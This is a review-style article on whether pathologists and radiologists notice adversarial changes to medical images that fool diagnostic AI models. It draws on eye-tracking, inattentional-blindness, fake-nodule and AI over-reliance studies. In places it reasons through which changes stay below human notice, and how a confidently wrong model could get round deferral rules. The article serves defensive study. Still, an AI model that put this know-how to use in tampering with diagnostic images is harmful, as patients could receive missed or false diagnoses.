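The most detailed recent data come from *PathoGaze1.0*, in which Thai, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 11 pathologists during 1,140 readings of lymph node slides. They told the pathologists to search as they would in the clinic. The recordings total 18.69 hours, or about 59 seconds per reading, and in the first of the two experiments that time included marking tumour and typing notes. The 15 mm square of tissue described earlier fills 448 screens at full resolution, so a pathologist would have to take in more than seven screens a second to cover it all in 59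 seconds.

Pathologists also differ a great deal in how they examine slides. One reached a decision on a slide with a large metastasis after only seven views, without zooming in far, while another used 175 views on a slide with a small metastasis.

By a rough calculation, pathologists look closely at only a small part of the tissue. They averaged about 150 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per reading. If each fixation gives a sharp view of a circle 2 degrees across, or about 2 cm on the 27-inch 4K monitor described earlier, 150 of them would cover 0.06% of the 15 mm square at full resolution, or 6% at the intermediate zoom of 2.5 µm per pixel. These figures are too high, because fixations overlap and some land on menus. Thai and colleagues have published their record of the view, zoom and gaze throughout each reading, so researchers could measure the coverage directly.

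### Experts look less, and look closer less often

Sudin, Searjeant and colleagues (2022), in *Digital pathology*, tracked five pathologists with 1.5 to 40 years of experience as they read 20 breast biopsies. The least experienced averaged 170 seconds and 65.5 fixations per slide, while the most experienced averaged 101 seconds and 33.1 fixations. These fixation counts are far lower than those from Thai and colleagues, so the two teams' equipment or definitions probably differ. All five pathologists preferred 5× magnification. The more experienced readers spent more of their time at lower magnifications, changed zoom more often and were more accurate.

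In *An analysis of pathologists viewing processes*, Ghezloo, Wang and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern with skin biopsies. Among the 32 pathologists they recorded, those with specialist training or a heavier caseload used a lower average zoom.

Zooming in may still help. In the same recordings, *Automated analysis of whole slide digital skin biopsy images* (Nofallah, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that correct diagnoses were associated with a higher average zoom (odds ratio 1.26, where 1 would mean no association) and with spending more of the time on the region that an expert panel had marked as decisive (1.35). *More scanning, but not zooming, is associated with diagnostic accuracy* (Drew, Lavelle and colleagues, 2021) studied 92 pathologists reading breast biopsies and found that accuracy was associated with moving quickly across the tissue, but not with zooming in and out quickly.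 The best way to search may depend on the tissue. But if experts reach a diagnosis with fewer looks and lower magnification, they are less likely than trainees to have an altered pixel on the screen at full size.

A trainee may also be more likely to look at a garish patch. *Eye Movements as an Index of Pathologist Visual Expertise*, a pilot study with seven pathologists, used software to pick out regions that are eye-catching but irrelevant to the diagnosis. Less expert readers were more likely than experts to look at these regions and to return to them.

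### Missing things they are looking for

Pathologists often miss small metastases, even though they are looking for them and the metastases are much larger than most adversarial patches. Thai and colleagues report the share of correct diagnoses by the size of the largest tumour deposit on the slide.

| Tumour on the slide | Width | Correct, first experiment | Correct, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
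| Isolated tumour cells | up to 0.2 mm | 10.0% | 1 of 14 readings |
| Micrometastasis | 0.2 to 2 mm | 41.2% | 49.2% |
| Macrometastasis | over 2 mm | 94.7% | 94.7% |

An 84-pixel patch is only 0.04 mm wide at 0.5 µm per pixel. Comparing it with a few tumour cells in a lymph node understates, in one respect, how easily pathologists could notice it, because the tumour cells can look much like the cells around them, whereas a garish patch doesn't look like tissue.

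The percentages also don't show why a pathologist missed a tumour. Thai and colleagues distinguish four kinds of error. In a navigation error, the tumour never appears on the screen at a high enough zoom. In a search error, the pathologist never looks directly at it. In a recognition error, the pathologist looks at it for less than half a second, and in a decision error, the pathologist looks at it for longer but still gets the diagnosis wrong. A pathologist can miss an adversarial change in the same ways.

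### A simple model of noticing

To notice a change, a pathologist must view the place at sufficient zoom, the change must be visible there, and she must recognise it as abnormal. The chance of all three is

P(noticed) = P(viewed) × P(visible, if viewed) × P(recognised, if visible)

"Viewed" means that the place is on the screen at sufficient zoom and that the pathologist is looking at or near it. The next table gives some examples. The 0.06% comes from the calculation above, and the 10% is the 6% rounded up, because people can notice a patch without looking directly at it. All the other values are guesses, chosen only to illustrate how the model works.

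| Change and place | Viewed | Visible | Recognised | Noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow pixel, random place | 0.06% | 30% | 10% | 0.002% |
| Yellow pixel, on a cell the pathologist is likely to check | 50% | 30% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Garish 50-pixel patch, random place | 10% | 90% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Garish 50-pixel patch, in the decisive region | 90% | 90% | 50% | 41% |
| Disguised 50-pixel patch, in the decisive region | 90% | 10% | 50% | 4.5% |

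The result for the pixel in a random place hardly depends on the guesses, because a pathologist almost never looks there at full resolution. Even if she spotted and recognised every odd pixel she looked at, she would find this one on only about one slide in 1,700. Better eyesight, training or monitors would therefore make little difference.

The 41% for the patch in the decisive region is much less certain, because it depends on a 50% chance of recognising the patch. If that chance were 10%, she would notice the patch 8% of the time, and if it were 90%, 73% of the time. The 90% chance of viewing the place is easier to defend, because the pathologists who correctly diagnosed 94.7% of the slides with large metastases must have looked at some of the tumour.

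The attacker's method therefore matters, because it limits where the change can go. An attacker who hides a dividing cell by changing one pixel probably has to change it on or near that cell, where a pathologist counting dividing cells looks closely. An attacker who adds faint noise to a single tile could choose an uninteresting area of fat.

A second pathologist would help less than the model predicts. If the two readings were independent, the chance that at least one of them noticed the patch would be 65%, up from 41% for a single reading. But pathologists tend to look at the same suspicious tissue, so the second is likely to skip places that the first skipped.

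### Looking without seeing

People often fail to notice something in plain view when their attention is on another task. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five papers that tested for it in radiology.

In the best-known study of how radiologists miss unexpected objects, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in five sets of chest CT images. They had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last set. Twenty of the radiologists did not see it, although eye tracking showed that most of them had looked directly at it.

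A gorilla has no medical meaning, so radiologists might reasonably filter it out. Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) therefore tested something that matters to patients. They gave 50 radiologists CT scans to check for lung cancer, and the last scan showed a breast mass 9.1 cm wide, which 66% of them did not report. When they asked another 30 radiologists to look for a broader range of abnormalities, only 3% missed the mass.

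This suggests that whether people notice an object depends more on what they are looking for than on its size. A pathologist searching for metastases is not looking for square patches or yellow pixels. She may also miss more once she has found a tumour, because, according to the same review, radiologists who notice one abnormality in an image are less likely to notice others.

A garish patch on a slide should be easier to notice than the gorilla in these experiments, though nobody has measured by how much. The gorilla was grey like the CT images around it, whereas a patch can have colours that stained tissue never has. Radiologists also scroll through a stack of images, so an object is in view only briefly, while a pathologist can stay on one field as long as she likes.

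### When the target is rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched for an object that was present 50%, 10% or 1% of the time. They missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the objects, respectively. Earlier radiology studies found that doctors were more likely to miss wrist fractures and blood clots in the lung when these were less common.

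Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% of the same cancers in the later session.

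Adversarial changes are far rarer than breast cancer, with no known case on a real patient's slide. Extending the trend to predict a particular miss rate would be a mistake, because everyone in these experiments knew what the target was. Most pathologists aren't looking for adversarial changes at all, so rarity and inattentional blindness probably both make the changes easier to miss.

The mammography result also matters for interpreting future experiments with altered slides. If pathologists know that half the slides in a test carry a patch, they will probably find many more patches than they would in routine work.

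### Does expertise help?

Pathologists spend years learning what normal tissue looks like, so they might be unusually good at noticing something that doesn't belong. They also rarely raise false alarms. In two experiments by Thai and colleagues, pathologists correctly diagnosed 100% and 98.4% of the benign slides. A pathologist could therefore plausibly notice a cluster of colours that no stain produces, even without having heard of adversarial patches.

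The gorilla experiment gives some support for this. Drew, Võ and Wolfe also tested people without medical training, and none of them noticed the gorilla, so the radiologists did slightly better. But in a similar test, described in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and asked people to compare the print with another. Professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss the gorilla when it was large. Robson and Tangen think this is a sign of skill, because experts filter out whatever is irrelevant to the comparison.

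Both findings could apply to pathologists, depending on where the change is and what it looks like. A pathologist has to deal with a patch that covers part of a suspicious gland, because it interferes with the diagnosis, but her training should lead her to ignore a patch on healthy fat. In the pilot study, experts tended to ignore eye-catching but irrelevant regions, which supports this, although seven pathologists are too few to confirm it.

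### Dust, folds and seams

A pathologist who notices an odd pixel or region can take it for an ordinary flaw, because almost every slide has some. In *GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection*, software found at least one pixel of artefact on 97.1% of slides, and artefacts covered a median of 1.46% of the tissue. On the 15 mm square, that would be about 3.3 mm², nearly 2,000 times the area of an 84-pixel patch at 0.5 µm per pixel. Research slides are no cleaner. *GrandQC* reports that artefacts affect 2% to 10% of the area in TCGA, a large public collection of tumour slides.

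Many of these flaws resemble adversarial changes in some way:

- **Dust and scratches** leave dark spots, which *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology* calls probably the most common artefact. A dark altered pixel or a small dark patch could pass for one.
- **Folds** occur in more than 40% of cases, according to *Deep Learning-Assisted Quality Control of Histology Teaching Slides*. They darken the tissue and distort its structure. *Improving the visualization and detection of tissue folds in whole slide images* notes that such artefacts may not matter much to a pathologist at a microscope, so she has little reason to dwell on them.
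- **Stitching errors** happen when the scanner joins neighbouring images badly. They can leave straight edges, which would otherwise be one of the clearest signs of a pasted square.
- **Pen marks** put strong colours on the slide that have nothing to do with the stain, but they are usually far larger than a patch.

In *Digital Pathology Implementation in Private Practice*, staff checking scans found problems such as blur, stripes and stitching errors on 545 of 2,963 slides (18.4%). If one slide in a million carried an adversarial patch, and every patch looked like one of these problems, only about one in 184,000 apparently flawed slides would carry a patch. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, but a pathologist who assumes that an odd region is an ordinary flaw will nearly always be right.

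A pathologist who zoomed in and thought about it could tell many garish patches from ordinary flaws in the image. Dust doesn't produce a pure yellow pixel, and a stitching error usually runs along a whole seam instead of enclosing a square the size of a nucleus. But she has little reason to spend time on a flaw that doesn't hide the tissue she needs.

Like stray tissue, such a flaw can still mislead the AI. In the stress test, adding images of threads to tissue tiles lowered the model's score from a perfect 1.0 to 0.92. Larger and more numerous dark spots also lowered its accuracy.

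## What happened when specialists were shown altered medical images?

In one small test, noise that reversed an AI model's answers left a pathologist's diagnoses almost unchanged. In another, a doctor could not reliably see the noise until it was over a hundred times stronger than the level that fooled the model. Both tests used small tiles, so neither reader had to search a whole slide. The larger experiments used other kinds of medical images. Radiologists accepted as real nearly all the fake tumours that software had added to CT scans, and most of them even after a warning. However, those fakes imitated real anatomy, unlike a garish patch on a slide.

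### One pathologist and 20 tumour tiles

Foote and colleagues took their tiles from breast slides at 0.25 µm per pixel. Each tile showed a 56 µm square of tissue, about 1/72,000 of the area of the 15 mm square described earlier. They counted a tile as tumour if it held at least five tumour cells, and asked the pathologist to apply the same rule. The pathologist labelled each of the 20 tumour tiles four times, twice in its original version and twice in its altered version.

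| Reader | Originals recognised as tumour | Altered versions recognised as tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist, first set | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Pathologist, second set | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| AI model | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The model's scores reflect the team's decision to pick only tiles on which the attack had worked. Even so, the noise clearly did not have the same effect on the pathologist as on the model.

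A test this small could easily have missed a smaller effect. The pathologist was correct on 18 of 20 altered tiles, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99% for the true success rate. The second set hardly narrows this range, because it uses the same tiles and the same reader.

Another way to see the limit is to take the 18 originals that the pathologist recognised in the second set and suppose that the attack spoiled none of them. (The paper gives totals and not the result for each tile.) If an attack spoils a share p of correct diagnoses, the chance of seeing no failure in 18 tiles is

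(1 − p)¹⁸

Even a perfect result would not have ruled out an attack that spoils about 15% of correct diagnoses, because the chance of a perfect result is still 5% when p is 0.15. Only one pathologist was tested, so the result can't be used to estimate how much others might differ.

The test also had no healthy tiles, so a reader who answered "tumour" every time would have scored 20 out of 20. It therefore could not show whether noise can make healthy tissue look malignant to a pathologist.

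It is hard to tell how strong the noise was, because Foote and colleagues do not state which limit, if any, they used for the tiles they showed the pathologist. They attacked the model under four separate limits: the share of pixels changed, the average change, the root-mean-square change and the largest change. Every attack succeeded even under strict limits, including the 20% of pixels and the half step mentioned earlier. If they used the half-step limit for the pathologist's tiles, the two versions would differ by at most one step after saving, and it would be surprising if the pathologist had treated them differently. The result is more informative if they used no limit.

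The experiment doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the changes are imperceptible to lay people and trained pathologists. Foote and colleagues report no test with lay people and, as noted earlier, did not ask the pathologist whether the tiles looked strange.

### One doctor and three tiles at 50 strengths

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues did ask about noise. In the test described earlier, they showed one doctor three tiles of kidney cancer tissue, each 256 µm wide, with noise at 50 strengths from 0 to 0.5. The doctor did not know the noise strength and sorted the images into "noise detectable" and "no noise detectable".

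To turn these answers into a threshold, the team fitted a logistic curve, which assumes that the chance of seeing the noise rises with its strength in an S-shape:

P(noise seen) = 1 / [1 + exp(−k(ε − ε₀))]

The threshold ε₀ is the strength at which the probability reaches 50%, and k sets how steep the curve is. The threshold was 0.19 for noise computed against a ResNet, an older type of network, and 0.13 for a vision transformer. The next table gives the much lower strengths at which the models failed. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the steps assume that ε runs from 0 to 1.

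| Attack strength (ε) | Steps of 0–255 | ResNet, kidney cancer | Transformer, kidney cancer | ResNet, stomach cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0.960 | 0.958 | 0.782 |
| 0.00025 | 0.06 | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.380 |
| 0.00075 | 0.19 | 0.749 | 0.908 | 0.029 |
| 0.0015 | 0.38 | 0.429 | 0.827 | 0.000 |

The doctor's threshold of 0.19 is about 127 times the strength in the last row and 760 times the strength at which the stomach cancer model already performed worse than chance. These ratios hold on any scale, as long as the observer test used the same scale as the model tests.

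The test was small, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters for these attacks. If the 50 strengths were evenly spaced, they were about 0.01 apart, and the weakest noise the doctor saw was nearly seven times as strong as the noise in the last row. No one tested whether that fainter noise is visible, but rounding would remove it when the image is saved to a file or shown on an ordinary 8-bit screen.

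With stronger attacks, an attacker can be much less confident that noise below the threshold will go unnoticed. The threshold is the strength at which the doctor saw the noise half the time, so weaker noise may also be visible on some tiles. For example, the fixed pattern from Wang and colleagues changes values by up to 20 steps, or 0.078. With a threshold of 0.13, a reader would see noise of that strength about 26% of the time if k were 20, but only 4% if k were 60. Both values of k are invented, since the article gives only the thresholds.

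The thresholds may also be too high, because ε is the largest change the attack may make and the actual changes can be smaller. For example, if an attack moves each value by 2 steps in each of ten rounds, no value can end up more than 20 steps from where it started, even if ε allows 100. A doctor who first saw noise at a nominal 48 steps would then have seen a change of at most 20 steps. This could also help explain why the doctor's thresholds were so far above what the eye can detect in simple striped patterns.

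Only three of the images for each network had no added noise, far too few to measure how often the doctor reported noise that wasn't there. The difference between 0.19 and 0.13 could also be due to chance, but it has a plausible explanation. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that the transformer noise lined up with the small squares into which that network divides a tile, and regular edges are easier to see than formless grain.

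If the difference is real, it matters for a defender. When the team raised the attack strength from 0.0015 to 0.1, the share of 450 tiles that the attack could flip rose from 50% to only 64% against the ResNet, but from 14% to 61% against the transformer. An attacker therefore gains little by risking visible noise against the ResNet, while a tougher model can lead an attacker to use noise that a reader might see. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues place 0.1 "at the threshold for human perception", although they measured thresholds of 0.13 and 0.19. An attacker may not need noise that strong, though, since the one-tile attack by Liu and colleagues needed only 4 steps, or about 0.016.

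### Patches, single pixels and whole slides

Neither test included an adversarial patch, a single changed pixel or a whole slide. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues left one-pixel attacks to future work. Foote and colleagues attacked their model by changing a fifth of the pixels, but it is unknown whether the pathologist was shown any of those tiles. The pathology studies of patches and single pixels described earlier also report no tests with readers.

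This gap in the evidence is filled mostly with opinion. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) write in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* that sticker-like patches are often obvious because they break the consistent look of an image. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't include such patches.

The noise tests don't show whether readers would notice a patch. A threshold in ε describes a faint change spread over the whole tile, while a patch may be visible because of its colour or edges. Cropping the image also affects the visibility of a patch more. A reader looking at a tile 224 pixels wide would be unlikely to miss a garish square 50 pixels wide, which covers 5% of the tile but less than a millionth of the slide.

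### Fake and erased tumours on CT scans

Evidence on whether specialists notice altered images without being told to look for changes comes from radiology. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built software that adds lung tumours to CT scans or erases them. It cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the centre, and uses a neural network to fill the gap to match the surroundings. One network, trained on scans with large nodules, fills the gap with a nodule. Another, trained on tiny benign nodules, fills it with healthy-looking lung. The software then adds noise to hide any blur and pastes the cube back.

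Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each diagnosed 80 complete scans, taking about 10 minutes per scan. Mirsky and colleagues asked them to report nodules wider than 3 mm and did not tell them that anyone had tampered with the scans. The table combines the three radiologists' results.

| Type of scan | Scans | Readings | Readings that reported cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
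| Untouched, no cancer | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Untouched, with cancer | 10 | 30 | 29 |
| Healthy, with fake nodules added | 30 | 90 | 89 |
| With cancer, nodules erased | 30 | 90 | 9 |

The radiologists read the untouched scans almost perfectly, so their errors on the altered ones came from the tampering. Counted by patient, erasing the nodules fooled them in 81 of 90 readings, or 90%. Mirsky and colleagues give 94% in one place and 95.8% in another, which is closer to the rate per nodule.

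Afterwards, Mirsky and colleagues asked the three radiologists whether anything had looked abnormal. Between them they had made 180 readings of altered scans, but only one radiologist mentioned anything, which was some noise where the software had erased a nodule. The radiologists may have seen other oddities and forgotten them or thought them too trivial to mention, but the result fits the gorilla experiment described earlier, and the researchers suggest the same explanation.

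The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to find the fake and erased nodules in 20 new scans, five of each type. After the warning, the share of fake nodules that passed as real fell from 99% to 70% according to the paper's results section, or to 60% according to its introduction. The warning helped much less with erased nodules, which the radiologists still missed 90% or 87% of the time, respectively.

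For the second result, the radiologists made 30 judgements of places where the software had erased a nodule, and recognised the tampering in two. In 23 judgements of untouched places, they wrongly reported an erased nodule five times. Their average accuracy on this task was 39%, worse than tossing a coin, and they had little confidence in their answers.

A radiologist who suspects tampering can inspect a fake nodule, but nothing marks the place where a real one was erased. A pathologist can likewise inspect an adversarial patch on a slide. Faint noise is more like the erased nodule, because even a pathologist who knows about the attack doesn't know where to look.

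Mirsky and colleagues also tried a cruder attack. Their program cut real nodules out of some patients' scans and pasted them into other patients' scans without blending them in. One radiologist looked at ten of these scans mixed with ten scans of real cancer, and recognised all ten pastes. The pasted nodules cut through airways, had borders that didn't line up, or had a different grain from the surrounding tissue. The radiologist also called three of the ten real scans fake. This radiologist had already spotted a telltale pattern in the earlier test and spent about two hours on the 20 scans, so the result is close to a best case for detection.

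The result suggests that pathologists might notice a square pasted inside tissue. It applies less well to the case Irmakci and colleagues imagined, where a stray piece of real tissue lies on an empty part of the slide. Such a piece has no surrounding tissue to look out of place against, and it looks the same as a real contaminant.

### Training five radiologists on fake mammograms

Zhou and colleagues asked specialists directly whether mammograms were authentic. They trained neural networks to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and to remove it from mammograms with cancer. An AI model misclassified the altered versions of 251 of the 363 images it had originally classified correctly.

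Five radiologists specialising in breast imaging then marked individual images as real, not real or unsure. In the first session they saw 100 images that they knew were real. In the second they saw another 100 real images without being told that they were real, and three of the five accepted only 53% to 60% of them. Being asked whether the images were real was evidently enough to make them suspicious, although the images had a lower resolution than a normal mammogram and may have looked slightly odd for that reason.

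In the third session, half of the 436 images were fake. The radiologists then studied 100 training examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between them, before judging 440 new images. In the table, "real images doubted" includes the few that a reader marked as unsure.

| Reader (years in breast imaging) | Fakes caught, before training | Real images doubted, before | Fakes caught, after training | Real images doubted, after |
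|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 6% | 30% | 15% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 0% | 51% | 3% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 6% | 70% | 5% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 39% | 27% | 35% |

In Zhou and colleagues' figures, only Reader 3 clearly improved after the training, although they conclude that it helped four of the five readers recognise fakes with little or no loss in recognising real images. Reader 2 caught 14 percentage points more fakes but also doubted 16 points more real images, so she had become more suspicious rather than more skilled. Reader 1 caught about as many fakes as before and raised more false alarms, and Reader 4 hardly changed.

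A simple way to separate a reader's skill from her suspicion is to subtract the percentage of real images she doubted from the percentage of fakes she caught. Someone who guesses scores about zero, however suspicious she is. The five readers averaged 29 points before the training and 27 after it, so looking at 100 worked examples did not, on average, make them better at telling real images from fakes.

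Better training might help more, since nobody explained the examples or answered questions about them. Spending longer on each image did not seem to help. Before the training, Reader 4, the most accurate, spent about 7 seconds per image, and Reader 5, the least accurate, spent about 19 seconds.

### Computer-generated tissue

In the study with by far the most participants, *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data* (2024), Hartung, Reuter and colleagues used the image-generating model Stable Diffusion to make artificial images of mouse kidney tissue. Each image was centred on a glomerulus, one of the kidney's filtering units. In an online survey, 816 people tried to tell eight artificial images from eight genuine ones.

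People who had never seen such images got 54.5% right, barely better than chance. Those with experience of histology, the study of tissue under a microscope, got 69.3% right. Hartung and colleagues call the second group experts, though most were undergraduates, and expect that a practising pathologist would do better. They also note that everyone knew to expect artificial images, which probably made detection easier.

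Individual ability evidently varied. If every member of the experienced group had had the same 69.3% chance of getting each image right, one or two of the 526 would have got all 16 right, but ten did. A laboratory might therefore gain more from finding people with a talent for this than from training everyone, but Hartung and colleagues did not retest the ten to see whether they could do it again.

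Detection also depended on the quality of the fakes. Participants recognised artificial images more easily than genuine ones when the model had learned from three real pictures, but less easily when it had learned from 15. A detection rate measured with one generator is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another.

*Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* tested researchers with substantial scientific training on images of western blots (a laboratory test for proteins) and xenografts (tumours transplanted into animals). They could not reliably tell manipulated images from authentic ones. In *When expertise fails*, 31 dermatologists looked for an AI-generated picture among photographs of vitiligo, a disease that causes pale patches of skin. Residents, who are still in training, identified it more often than senior dermatologists did.

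The vitiligo study used only one artificial image, so a different one could easily reverse its ranking of residents and seniors. The residents relied mainly on a general impression, while the experts could name specific biological errors in the image once they knew the answer. The experts apparently had the knowledge to expose the fake but did not apply it until then.

### What carries over to slides

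The fakes in these larger studies all had to convince a person. A painted nodule succeeds because it looks like a nodule, so a radiologist who reports cancer has read the image correctly. Most attacks on pathology models work differently, because noise barely changes how the tissue looks and a patch only has to change the model's output. The 99% success rate of the fake nodules therefore does not estimate how many patches a pathologist would miss. A closer match to the fake nodules would be an attack that paints convincing tumour cells into a slide, which would mislead both the pathologist and the model.

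Changes are probably harder to spot in slides because the images are larger. The CT scans in the first trial averaged about 224 slices of at least 512 × 512 pixels, or about 59 million pixels per scan, and the radiologists had about 10 minutes for each. The 15 mm square of tissue has about 60 times as many pixels, and the pathologists Thai and colleagues recorded took about one minute per slide. The mammogram and kidney studies required even less searching than the CT trial, since readers judged one picture at a time.

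A warning is likely to help more with adversarial changes that are easy to see than with faint noise, which it cannot make more visible. When Williams and colleagues broadened their instructions, far fewer radiologists overlooked the breast mass. Likewise, a pathologist who has heard about adversarial patches should be much less likely to dismiss a small multicoloured square as dust. But a pathologist who looks for noise she cannot see is most likely to end up doubting genuine images, as radiologists did in the second mammogram session.

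False alarms would become a burden in a laboratory, because almost none of its slides would be altered, whereas half the images in the third mammogram session were fake. Reader 4 caught 71% of the fakes and doubted 6% of the real images. If a pathologist did as well and one slide in 1,000 were altered, she would question about 60 genuine slides in every 1,000 and still miss the altered one 29% of the time. The rate of one in 1,000 is invented and probably far too high.

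Years of diagnostic practice do not seem to translate directly into skill at spotting manipulation. Reader 4 had half the experience of Reader 1 and caught more than twice as many fakes. The kidney study found that experience clearly helped, but it compared people who had studied tissue with people who had never seen any. Pathologists are probably better than the public at noticing that tissue looks wrong, but the most senior pathologist in a department may not be the best at it.

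Radiology also offers a better way to test whether an alteration changes a diagnosis. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, ten radiologists read the same 720 mammography exams. The researchers blurred each exam to a different degree for each radiologist, so they could compare diagnoses of the same exam at many levels of blur without asking anyone to read it twice. Only 62 of the 1,440 breasts had cancer, so the radiologists could not score well by calling everything malignant. Using this design with adversarial noise on tissue images would avoid two weaknesses of the 20-tile test, in which a single pathologist judged every tile four times and every tile contained tumour.

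## What besides the pixels could alert a reviewer?

A pathologist who cannot see an adversarial change may still notice that the AI's result doesn't fit the tissue. This helps when she can check the result by eye, but doctors often accept wrong AI results, and nobody can confirm a predicted mutation by looking. Heat maps of what the model relied on are a weaker guide, and the detection software tested so far raises many false alarms. A digital signature can reveal any change to a stored file, but not tampering after software has opened the file.

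### When the AI and the pathologist disagree

If an attack made a model report "no metastasis" on a slide where the pathologist had found one, she would see that the result contradicted her own reading. In the 20-tile test by Foote and colleagues, the model and the pathologist would have disagreed on 18 of the altered tiles.

But pathologists often disagree with AI even without an attack. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists graded 115 biopsies, mostly of the larynx, with and without AI. They disagreed with the AI in 32% of cases, and corrected an AI error in only about 30% of those. Disagreement like this gives a pathologist little reason to suspect tampering. The grades run from normal tissue to cancer, and neighbouring ones are hard to tell apart, so disagreement would be a stronger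 sign of tampering on a more clear-cut question.

Pathologists may also adopt the AI's error. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without AI. The AI raised their accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7%, but it showed a wrong result in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. In 93 of these (77.5%), the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's error.

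The 77.5% overstates the AI's influence, because in 81 of the 93 readings the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI, and had been right in only 12. Pathologists could diagnose the case correctly alone in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so they accepted the AI's error in at least 31% of such readings (12 of 39).

These were ordinary AI errors, which often fell on cases the pathologists also got wrong. An attacker could cause an error on an easy case, where a pathologist should be less willing to abandon her own reading. But a mammography experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives reason to doubt that her reluctance would be enough. In it, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

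When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The system was simulated, so its errors could fall on easy images too. In that respect the experiment is more like an attack on a trusted system than the lung study is.

If the result is a number, the pathologist may not notice a contradiction at all. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tiles, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate. In a formula fitted to the assisted answers, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Suppose an expert would say 30% alone, and an attack makes the AI say 10%. Leaving out the formula's constant term, she would settle on

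0.55 × 30 + 0.44 × 10 ≈ 21%

Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25%, so the false figure could change what happens to the sample even though she never accepted it. With a ten-second limit, the weights were almost equal (0.50 and 0.48).

In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), wrong AI advice moved an expert from the correct side of the 25% line to the wrong one. The 560 include estimates for which the AI was right, so the rate among estimates with wrong advice was higher than 7%.

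A viewer can also display the model's confidence. In the larynx study, the AI and the pathologist both missed a carcinoma in 19 assisted readings. These readings involved only six slides, all with low AI confidence scores. In five of the 19, the pathologist had found the carcinoma when working without AI. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues report that less experienced pathologists followed the AI despite the low score.

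A low confidence score might alert a reviewer to the fixed noise pattern from Wang and colleagues, which tends to spread the model's probabilities over several wrong answers. The method Foote and colleagues used can avoid this warning, because it can keep changing the image until the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

Laboratories could ask pathologists to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's, so that any disagreement is documented and someone can investigate it. This would not stop pathologists from changing their minds afterward. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants gave an answer before and after seeing the AI's feedback. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

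### Results that the eye cannot check

AI models also predict mutations and responses to treatment from ordinary stained tissue, which a pathologist may not be able to judge reliably herself. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Classification of Spitz Tumors* (2025), four pathologists tried to identify the genetic change behind Spitz tumours, skin growths that can resemble melanoma. They were right 35% of the time on average, compared with 52% for the AI. If an attack changed the AI's answer, a pathologist who disagreed would have little reason to trust her own. The pathologists averaged 77% on the easier question of whether a growth was a Spitz tumour or a melanoma.

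A genetic test could expose a false mutation result, but laboratories may use AI partly to avoid extra tests. Guo and colleagues estimate that their model could let a laboratory defer 44.5% of its orders for stains that reveal particular proteins. They would rely on the model only when it is highly confident, and in their study its highly confident predictions were nearly always right. An attacker who can make a model confidently wrong could exploit that rule to delay or prevent the stain that would have revealed the error. A false prediction of treatment response is even harder to catch, because the patient's outcome may not be known for months.

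### Would a heat map look wrong?

A heat map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the model. In examples from Foote and colleagues, the highlighting moved away from the tumour cells when an attack made the model classify a tumour tile as healthy, and towards the non-tumour cells when an attack made it classify a healthy tile as tumour.

A pathologist could probably catch the second error, because the map points to cells that she can see are normal. The first is more deceptive, because a map that highlights healthy cells looks like a reasonable explanation for "no tumour".

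Whether a map reveals an attack also depends on the type of network. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that a ResNet's map usually highlighted one region of a clean tile, but a much larger area after an attack. A vision transformer's map highlighted several regions even on clean tiles and did not visibly change under attack. A reviewer who didn't know which network had produced a map could mistake an attacked ResNet's map for a normal transformer map.

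The transformer's maps may have stayed stable partly because most of the fainter attacks on it failed. But if the maps also look normal when an attack succeeds, they would falsely reassure reviewers.

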